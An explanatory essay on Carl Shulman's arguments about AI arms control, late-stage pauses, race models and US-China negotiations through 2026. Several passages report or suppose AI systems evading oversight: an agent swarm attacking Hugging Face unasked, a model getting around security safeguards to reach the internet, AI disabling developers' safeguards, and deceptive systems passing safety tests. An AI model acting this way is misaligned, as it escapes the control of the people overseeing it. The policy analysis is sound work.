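# Carl Shulman on slowing AI, pauses and enforceable international agreements

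## Shulman's early papers on arms control for AI, 2009 to 2011

Carl Shulman, born about 1982, is a Canadian-American researcher who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the 2000s. He holds an unusual position on whether governments and companies should slow AI development. He considers the danger high, but he declined to back the six-month pause in AI training that an open letter proposed in 2023. He thinks a slowdown would be most valuable later, when AI begins to automate AI research, and that a binding agreement among the great powers may be the best outcome. His published work on such agreements begins with two short pieces, from 2009 and 2011, that compare AI with nuclear weapons.

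Shulman holds a philosophy degree from Harvard, attended law school at New York University and has worked at a law firm and a hedge fund, according to *Carl Shulman*, a profile on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He was also a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute when he wrote the two papers. By 2023 he was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. He is little known outside these circles, and much of his influence comes through other people's work. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a long interview from 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that many of his earlier guests had traced their biggest ideas directly to Shulman.

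### How AI could speed up AI research

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that begins when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1965. Shulman begins his explanation to Patel by asking how much more research effort each further step of progress takes.

Shulman drew on a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which covers a period when the computing power that a dollar buys rose a millionfold and the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold. A millionfold rise is about twenty doublings and an 18-fold rise is a little over four, so Shulman emphasises that each doubling of effort produced between four and five doublings of computing power. Some readers see diminishing returns in the same figures, since the industry needed more and more people to keep going. While the researchers are human, their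 number grows slowly and the rising difficulty holds progress back. Once AI systems can do the research, more computing power means a larger workforce, because twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of computing power then supplies more labour than the next one requires, and the surplus speeds up the research.

Shulman expects the first gains to come from software. A new chip design takes months to reach production and doesn't improve the chips already in use, whereas a better algorithm can run immediately on every chip a company has. In 2023 he assumed that better software doubled "effective compute", the useful work developers get from a given stock of chips, every eight months. If AI tools made researchers 50 or 100 per cent more productive, he reckoned, the doubling time might fall to four months. The resulting better models would then raise productivity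 further, cutting the doubling time to two months and then towards one.

He also estimated that each doubling of software would take perhaps 25 to 35 per cent more effort than the one before. If AI does all the work and each doubling of effective compute doubles its labour, each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. Starting from eight months, the next takes a little over five and the one after that about three and a half, and even an endless series would add up to roughly two years. A real explosion would stop before then, when better software could get nothing more out of the existing hardware. Shulman thinks the systems would be "wildly super intelligent" by that point.

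None of this requires an AI that matches people at everything. Weak systems are cheap to run, so a company can use thousands of them in place of one worker, take a majority vote among their answers, or have them write more practice problems than any human staff could. An AI with every human ability would arrive when the explosion was already far along. In 2023, factories were making tens of millions of advanced chips a year. Shulman said that if each chip did the work of forty people, the research workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

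Patel objected that a few exceptional people produce most of the breakthroughs, and that an AI unable to do those people's work would not speed up progress. Shulman thought there was a lot of truth in this. He replied that the stronger such bottlenecks are, the more of the gains come only once AI can do the whole job. Such bottlenecks therefore make the acceleration later and more sudden, with less gradual warning.

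AI research speeds up during this process, but the people supervising it do not. A three-month safety review spans less than half a doubling at the start and three doublings near the end. People could also read only a tiny fraction of what hundreds of millions of AI workers produced, so they would have to leave much of the checking to other AI systems. Shulman worried that the checkers might share the motives of the systems they check, and that all the safeguards could then fail together. He thought people would still have some influence, because if they inspect even a thousand random samples of the work and train the models on what they find, every copy in the next generation changes. That achieves more than a police force does by catching one crime in a million. Even so, he put the chance of an AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

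### The nuclear analogy and the 2009 paper

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) starts from a dispute about regulating AI. Several authors wanted rules to slow the field so that researchers had longer to make sure intelligent machines were safe and broadly beneficial. Believers in a coming "singularity", another name for the intelligence explosion, answered that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such rules, because a country that held back would lose ground to one that did not. Some of them pointed to failures in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

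Shulman asked how far that comparison holds. His paper, written for a European conference on computing and philosophy in July 2009, is about 1,800 words long by the count in Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*. It discusses how software as capable as a skilled human differs from nuclear weapons. The pessimists' argument relies on history, so if AI differs from the bomb in ways that affect bargaining between states, the nuclear record cannot settle whether the outcome with AI will be good or bad.

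A year later, the law professor John McGinnis took the pessimistic view, writing that a global agreement on AI-driven weapons "would face the same insuperable obstacles nuclear disarmament has faced" (quoted in Tomasik 2013, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*). He argued that such weapons bring a country power and prestige, and that no international institution can verify a ban. Later readers found two reasons in Shulman's paper to doubt that the obstacles are quite the same. AI might be so destabilising that leaders would cooperate more than usual, and early AI systems might help sift surveillance data for signs of a forbidden project.

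Tomasik mistakenly credits the 2009 paper to Shulman and Stuart Armstrong. Shulman wrote it alone, and their joint work came two years later.

### What Shulman and Armstrong added in 2011

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong published an extended abstract, a summary of a longer paper, on the website of the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. They began from the philosopher David Chalmers's point that humanity might be able to set off an intelligence explosion and still choose to restrict or slow the work that leads to it. An arms race works against such restraint. Chalmers had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. As Tomasik relates, their consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first.

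Shulman and Armstrong worried less about automated weapons than about how quickly new capabilities would appear. A state whose drones are slightly behind can still deter an attack with older arms, including nuclear ones. But a government might run an "AI Manhattan Project", gain sole access to advanced systems for a few months or years, and use them to start an intelligence explosion. Rivals a few months behind could then be many generations of technology behind, and that gap might let the leader safely disarm even a nuclear-armed country.

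Shulman's later figures illustrate the mechanism. If two countries have equal hardware but one is six months behind in software, that country has about 60 per cent of the leader's effective compute when software efficiency doubles every eight months, and one sixty-fourth when it doubles every month. The same six-month lead therefore gives a much larger advantage in effective compute when software improves faster, though turning that advantage into military power would take factories and time.

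To judge whether a government could get months ahead of its rivals, Shulman and Armstrong looked at when the first five nuclear powers first tested a bomb: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. These gaps opened up even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from a single technology that governments built in secret from the start. Shulman and Armstrong left the question open, because the answer depends on whether the leader's progress compounds faster than its methods leak out. They also wrote as though states would be the competitors, whereas by 2023 Shulman was picturing a very large company or group of companies, under close government interest and perhaps with government money.

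The second difference they draw from the nuclear case is the danger of development itself. Making a nuclear bomb is far less dangerous to the world than using one. Manhattan Project scientists did consider whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their informal calculations showed this to be extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis came only after the tests. No leader has had to decide whether to give up or delay a decisive advantage to avoid a serious risk of global catastrophe, so the nuclear record, Shulman and Armstrong noted, offers little evidence of what leaders would do.

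With AI they might have to. Systems with many different goals would find those goals easier to reach with more resources and with protection against attack. Such a system could behave well in safety tests, while it is weak, and do great harm once it is powerful. Shulman and Armstrong thought developers could very probably avoid this, given plenty of time and careful, centralised effort. A race takes the time away. More computing power, for example, lets AI systems run faster or in greater numbers, which speeds up the work and also puts it beyond detailed human supervision. The whole world shares the risk of an accident while the winner collects most of the benefit, so each competitor has reason to accept more danger than is good for everyone together. The race also favours whoever worries least, because the states with the rosiest estimates of the risk are the likeliest to take the lead.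 (Armstrong and Shulman later published a formal model of such a race with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.)

Another problem is that parties could cheat. Verification, or checking whether parties are keeping an agreement, is easier for nuclear weapons because they need rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment. Shulman and Armstrong argued that AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to carry out "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both throughout every participating country. This argument has held up only in part. In his interview with Patel, Shulman described a training run that would cost a hundred billion dollars and use a significant fraction of the world's capacity to make advanced chips, and a project of that size is hard to hide. But he also described software improvements that halved the computing power needed for the same result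 in under a year, so such a project could become much easier to conceal.

Enforcement, which means stopping or punishing a party that breaks the agreement, is difficult regardless of the size of the computers. States can respond to a nuclear violation after the fact, with sanctions or weapons programmes of their own. But a country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore such responses.

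### More to gain, and harder to agree

Shulman and Armstrong concluded from these differences that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. Both conclusions make sense given the consequences of a failed agreement.

Countries can tolerate one more state acquiring nuclear weapons. Deterrence has been fairly stable, the existing nuclear powers protect their allies, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But an AI system capable of starting an intelligence explosion would endanger every state as soon as it was built, either through an accident or because its owner could dominate the others. The losses might also be permanent. Survivors of a nuclear war that killed billions could probably rebuild, whereas AI systems that killed billions would probably leave no survivors, and a state that used its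 AI monopoly to entrench itself might never lose power.

The decisive value of a lead makes an agreement desirable, but it also gives states a strong reason to cheat. Hiding a few extra warheads gains a country little against a rival with thousands, but a country that hid an intelligence explosion might gain everything, and later punishment would not deter it. An AI agreement therefore has to provide for detecting violations early, which Shulman and Armstrong expected to be the hardest part. They saw two reasons for hope. The larger benefits of an AI agreement might persuade states to accept intrusive monitoring, and early AI systems might enforce the agreement.

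Tomasik quotes Ted Greenwood's 1986 finding that no arms control agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue, but also points to successful bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Few governments saw those weapons as the key to winning a war, let alone to prosperity, so the bans are weak evidence about a technology that might bring both.

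Shulman and Armstrong thought the prosperity AI promised would make it politically difficult to restrict. AI has civilian as well as military uses, and each small advance brings economic and humanitarian gains that far outweigh its immediate drawbacks. More advanced systems promise better health, greater wealth and help with problems such as climate change. A government that restricted AI would be asking its citizens to give up benefits they could already see to reduce the risk from an advance that was still "distant, novel, and unpredictable". Shulman and Armstrong judged that an outright ban would seem to need strong evidence of very high risks in the near term. They saw more promise in agreements that let development continue under tighter safety measures and shared the benefits among all the powers.

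## Why he would save a pause for when AI automates AI research

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months while governments worked out how to regulate them. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people who had declined to sign the letter, including the chief executives of several leading AI companies, signed the statement. Shulman likewise said he was for the statement and against the letter.

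He gave his reasons in 2024, at the end of a long interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Wiblin raised the subject because he had read Shulman's comment on a post about mandatory pauses.

### What six months would buy

Shulman thinks anyone who proposes a pause has to explain what would happen during it. The extra time might be used to make AI safer, regulate it better or avoid a geopolitical disaster, all of which matter more when AI is more powerful, and especially when it is changing quickly. He expects change to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research. At about the same point, AI might become able to attempt a takeover or undermine nuclear deterrence. An AI might then hack the servers it runs on and disable its developers' safeguards, so the developers would need to finish certain work on alignment (getting AI systems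 to do what people intend) before an AI could do this. Shulman said it could make "an enormous difference" whether they had two months, six months or two years for that work.

As an invented example, suppose AI is 36 months away from automating AI research, and the critical stage that follows lasts two months. A six-month pause today would lengthen the run-up by a sixth and leave the critical stage at two months. A six-month pause during the critical stage would make that stage eight months long, four times its original length. Researchers would also spend the later pause studying the dangerous systems themselves instead of much weaker ones.

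The advantage depends on the critical stage being short. If it lasted 24 months, six more months would lengthen it by only a quarter. Somebody also has to notice that the stage has begun and impose the slowdown before it ends. A government that took three months to act would miss a two-month stage, whereas it could impose an early pause without hurrying. Shulman's plan therefore needs good measurements of AI progress and a decision-maker who is ready to act on them.

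An early pause might even make the critical stage shorter. The 2023 letter covered the training of large models, and Shulman pointed out that companies could have kept building chip factories and data centres. A participant in the forum debate on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* thought progress might partly return to its old trend after a temporary slowdown, "such that powerful AI is delayed but crunch time is shortened". After a six-month pause, developers would enter the critical stage with six more months' worth of chips, which would let them run more AI systems as researchers. How much this matters depends on how much progress comes from chips and how much from the training runs that the pause would stop.

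Shulman also expects more political support for a late slowdown, because by then politicians would have clear evidence of what AI can do. One reason to doubt this, from his 2011 paper with Armstrong, is that the prosperity AI promises makes restriction unpopular. A system that can automate research would be worth far more, commercially and militarily, than the chatbots of 2023, so the pressure to continue would grow along with alarm about AI.

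### Who gains when the cautious stop

Shulman also objects that a voluntary early pause could do harm. If the pause included only companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement, the companies least concerned about the dangers would gain influence. Similarly, the United States and its allies led the world in chip technology, and a unilateral pause would shift influence to states that took no part.

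The pause would also shrink the leader's margin. If a company nine months ahead of its nearest rival stopped for six months while the rival carried on at full speed, it would have three months of its lead left to spend on safety when the critical stage arrived. This is why Shulman said that a voluntary pause might be "disproportionately giving up the opportunity" for a later one.

In a written exchange after the interview, Shulman considered three ways a unilateral pause might turn out better than this. The other country might gain such a large lead that it had room to be careful. It might feel less hurried and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had relied on copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. He thought the first two were possible but less likely than a tighter race. He saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to narrow and most of the slowing to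 come early, when it is less useful. He gave no numerical estimates, and a reader who thinks rivals depend heavily on copying could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

Shulman's objections don't apply to a pause that binds everyone. He said that he "might have a different view" of a binding international agreement with all the great powers behind it, and he thought that a deal to regulate the pace of an intelligence explosion might be the best outcome. The podcast's heading for the passage, "Why Carl doesn't support enforced pauses on AI research", is therefore misleading. Wiblin's introduction to the episode more accurately describes Shulman as opposed to voluntary pauses by companies and more favourable to binding international controls nearer the critical stage.

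Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a global pause, gave a similar account some time after the interview. She wrote that Shulman had messaged her to clarify that he meant unilateral pauses would be bad. The message was private, but her report fits what he has written publicly. He explained that his criticism concerned the 2023 letter, which was global in name but in practice applied only to the leading American company and would have left Chinese developers free to catch up.

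The clarification answers Shulman's worry about lost influence, which disappears if every rival stops, but not his point about timing. Six months are still worth more in the critical stage than earlier, so the world should save a global pause for then unless it could manage two.

People often confuse unilateral pauses with mutual ones. The blogger Scott Alexander mocked this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing that America and China slow down together and the other keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America paused.

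### What he would ask governments for instead

Wiblin added a political version of the argument, and Shulman agreed with it. At any given time the public will give up only so much for AI safety, so people who worry about extinction should look for policies that reduce the danger a lot without greatly annoying those who aren't worried. A six-month moratorium is a poor choice by this standard, because it infuriates everyone who wants the benefits of AI soon and has a small or uncertain effect on safety.

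Shulman treated this as separate from whether an early pause is a good idea. He thought an early pause was "probably bad on the merits", so he would not have voted for one even if campaigning for it took no resources. Even if it did some good, he would put it "quite far down the list" of things to ask of policymakers. He ranked intensive work on alignment above it, along with giving governments the ability to supervise AI companies and limit the worst corner-cutting in a race between them. He also favoured measures that appeal to people with different concerns, such as protection against AI-assisted coups and bioterrorism.

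Shulman liked one policy that was already in place. The *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to give the government information about the training of powerful new models. Officials could then monitor development and regulate it as evidence of danger appeared. Shulman thought that this slowed progress only slightly and kept a later pause possible. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

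On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the audits will be both internal and external, and that the White House is considering whether to make the Accord legally binding. Outside auditors could learn things that a report to the government would leave out, but a voluntary promise is weaker than a legal duty. The Accord also wasn't meant to slow AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

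### The case for asking early

Campaigners for a pause do not accept that asking for one now uses up political support that will be needed later. Elmore argues that support grows as more people hear about the idea and discuss it. A frightening accident will help only if people already see a pause as the way to prevent such accidents, so campaigners have to spread the idea beforehand. She thinks nobody can reliably time a request for a pause, and that waiting until the last possible minute is a fragile plan. In her view, AI is already too dangerous, and companies should stop first and settle the details afterwards.

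In 2022, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made a related argument based on research about American presidents. A president who gets a bill through Congress tends to gain influence and find the next bill easier to pass. By the same logic, an early pause would make a later one more likely.

Events since 2023 partly support the campaigners. Companies ignored the pause letter, yet three years later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all speaking favourably of slower development, so asking early evidently did not ruin the idea. But because nobody paused in 2023, the episode doesn't show whether an actual pause would have used up public patience. The comparison with presidents is also loose, because a new law often has visible beneficiaries, while six months without new models, followed by no disaster, could look like a false alarm.

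Campaigners could also ask now for a law that would start a pause later, once a trigger is met, such as a measured acceleration in AI research. That would help with the weakest part of Shulman's plan, the need to act within a few months.

Some critics think that stopping too soon would do little harm. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that too much regulation would do minuscule harm compared with too little, and that a society which stopped AI development would be unlikely to stay stopped for extremely long. This is a good reply to people who fear losing the benefits of AI, but it doesn't address Shulman's objection that a badly designed early pause could itself make a catastrophe more likely.

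### The argument in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has come to a similar view about timing. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, and he asks, as Shulman did, what anyone would have done with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

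Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing AI down. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

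His essay sets out three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek worldwide coordination. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. In November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

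Anthropic's own measures are modest. It has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would limit Anthropic to 26 generations of models a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to between four and six. The wait also becomes more valuable as progress accelerates, much as Shulman's argument implies. Fourteen days is about a seventeenth of the eight-month doubling time for software that he assumed in 2023, but nearly half of a one-month doubling time.

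Shulman's forecast about political will looks half right so far. Alarm has grown with AI's capabilities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI too delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet. But the delays amount to only weeks, and both companies acknowledge that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company is winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. His objection fits Shulman's preference for government supervision better than it fits the Accord.

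The evidence suggests that the critical stage is close but has not arrived. Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its successors without people but may be able to soon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times.

A near doubling of speed is close to the first step in the sequence Shulman described to Patel, though we can't tell from it what share of the research AI is doing. A late slowdown, meaning one that starts when AI is about to automate AI research, would start at roughly this point.

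The same months show how hard it would be to act in time. Amodei published his first essay in mid-September, and Anthropic announced the 14-day wait eleven weeks later. Those eleven weeks are longer than the whole critical stage in the example above, even though only one company was involved and its chief executive already wanted to slow down.

### Stopping alone, on conditions

The autumn's argument about whether a safety-minded company should stop by itself centred on Shulman's worry about handing the lead to others. Alexander attacked a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". But in a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems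 Deeply Confused*, agrees that Alexander still supports a global pause, but thinks that people who are building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

Alexander's fallback, "plan C", is for the more careful companies to get as far ahead as they can, use their lead for safety work and release their most powerful AI only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them. It relies on the same advantage Shulman sees in a large lead. Vitalik Buterin replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same plan as an openly nationalist race, since in both cases people who believe they are the good side accelerate to stay ahead. Shulman and Armstrong had noted in 2011 the related danger that a race favours whoever is most optimistic about the risks.

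In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a more limited unilateral pause, in which a company stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its rivals do not pause as well. This answers much of Shulman's objection, because the company can decide in advance how much of its lead to risk. A company with a nine-month lead that tried a two-month pause would lose at most two months of that lead, and it would learn whether its rivals were willing to stop.

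It is hard to tell whether rivals have stopped. Irving doubts that companies would agree to a conditional pause more readily than to a simple one, because they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do. His own proposal has the same problem, since a rival might announce a pause and continue in secret, or slow down for reasons of its own. Anthropic's delay until January avoids this problem by using a different condition. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if its own safety and security work is not far enough along, whatever its rivals are doing.

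## Whether the United States and China could agree to slow down

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman ranked three ways the world might go through the period when AI is close to fully automating AI research. An international deal that regulates the pace of progress might be best. A race between large international blocs with a wide gap between them would be second best, because the leader could spend six or twelve months on safety instead of the two that a close race would allow. He thought the worst could be companies racing neck and neck in a "corporate free-for-all". Whether the world gets a deal or a race between blocs depends mostly on the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

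### A shared interest and a shared fear

In the second half of his 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman explained why the great powers might cooperate. The United States, the European Union, Russia and China would all like to prevent AI from overthrowing every human government, including their own. Competition is the only reason to rush through an intelligence explosion in a few months instead of a couple of years. He said that taking one, two or three years would be a clear win if it averted a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Rushing would make sense only if a government valued the time saved at more than a tenth of everything it stood to lose.

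But the same governments distrust one another. AI would expand industry, and then military production, so quickly that a major power that missed the expansion would be "helpless" against one that had gone through it. Each government might therefore race because it expects the others to, even if it would prefer that everybody slow down.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The paper defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. This definition includes no penalty for a catastrophe, though in Shulman's account the risk of one is what gives the great powers a reason to cooperate. Real officials might also give that risk little weight. *Superintelligence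 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Shulman thinks whether the two countries could agree depends a lot on how visible the danger is. He compares it to climate change, where governments did more as the evidence became overwhelming, though less than they should have. If an experiment caught an AI system planning to seize power, each government would become more willing to slow down and more confident that its rivals were willing too, since they would all see the same evidence. But a deceptive AI system might behave well in such experiments.

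Successful alignment work could also undo a deal. Shulman warned that once the risk had fallen to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, people would round it to zero and go ahead. He still thought the extra time was worth having, because governments could use it to make their projects more transparent and respond to each other's moves.

### The arithmetic of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race without a deal, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

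Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), where s is the chance that the leader's AI is safe and 1 − e is the value to the follower of a rival's success. The follower is indifferent when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ/e. If the leader is any more careful than that, the follower has a reason to overtake it. When Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

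With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The follower could win by dropping its safety level to 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win at 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind.

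To raise safety to 0.8, the leader needs either twice the lead or half the enmity. Shulman's second-best outcome relies on the lead. A deal could instead reduce the enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues thought that building trust, sharing technology or merging projects could do this.

Their formulas also give the average risk for different numbers of teams and different amounts of information. With µ set to 1, the chance of disaster is:

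| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger here. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger rises because the average gap between the top two teams shrinks from a third to a sixth as the field grows from two teams to five. The exception is at higher values of µ, where capability matters much more than risk-taking, when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the best team in a large field is rarely weak.

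Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that knowing where teams stand in the race can increase the danger. Teams that know nothing about their position take moderate precautions, but a leader that knows its rival is close behind abandons almost all precautions.

In this simplified model, all teams have the same enmity and choose their safety level once. They can't decline to build the AI, and they can't watch a rival and respond. Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements could move the teams to a safer outcome, but they don't model one. Their result therefore shows why a deal would be valuable but gives little evidence about whether governments could keep it.

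*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to that question. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the risk of disaster is low and hold back if it is high. At risk levels in between, either pattern can sustain itself. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Shulman's hopes for clear evidence fit the model, because governments that learned the risk was high would have reason to stop racing and hold back.

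They find that openness makes restraint easier to sustain, the reverse of the 2013 result on information. A firm that sees a rival speeding up can speed up too, and that prospect discourages cheating. But if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, a cheat can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Governments that deal with each other for years are more like these firms than like the teams in the 2013 model, which move only once.

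### What a lead does to the bargaining

Shulman told Patel that a country a year or two ahead has "plenty of breathing room" and can put off dangerous steps. But a lead that long also gives the leader less reason to bargain and leaves the rival facing the helplessness Shulman described. The 2013 formula can illustrate the problem, although the original model treats lead and enmity as unrelated. If enmity stays at 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the longer lead alarms the rival and enmity rises to 1, safety stays at 0.4.

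Shulman told 80,000 Hours that some of the hardest negotiations would be those in which one country is well ahead in AI. The country behind can't judge the leader's AI for itself, and the leader may not want to hand the system over for inspection, because much of its bargaining power comes from that system.

A country that is behind may also be unlikely to hold back. In the cooperative strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader stops and waits while the follower races to catch up, and the two pause together only once they are level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to unsafe development in a simplified game. Such a game is weak evidence about governments, but the finding fits Shulman's worry about the fear of being left behind.

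The American lead is well under a year by the available measures. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. The research group Epoch AI had put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. These figures compare only released models, and a lab's best internal system may be further ahead.

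The gap in computing power looks much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. This estimate doesn't measure the gap between the two countries' total computing power. But if chips can do the work of researchers, as Shulman expects, a country with far more chips could turn a three-month lead into a much larger one during an intelligence explosion.

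Until that happens, a three-month lead doesn't give the United States Shulman's second-best outcome. A leader that spent six extra months on safety would fall three months behind unless its rival slowed down too.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown because he says it would help China catch up, according to *Bessent*, an Associated Press report on talks in New York in September (Sedensky, 2026). There, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), which removed one of the most obvious things the United States could offer in return for restraint.

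Trump and Xi Jinping agreed later that week to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements that the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would also compare how they test advanced models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), he added that their interests "will not always coincide", and the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

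The incident channel could still help with the visibility problem. If an AI system got out of control in one country and that country's government promptly told the other, both governments would have the kind of shared evidence that Shulman thinks makes cooperation easier. But a week after the speech, with the November round of talks still to come, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

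### Seek a deal now, or expect Beijing to cheat

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks Washington should ask for much more. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". American restraint alone therefore can't be enough. The group estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei recommends would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day version, if kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks.

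Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then push hard for an international slowdown. If talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but go as slowly as they could without losing to China. The United States would also try to slow China down.

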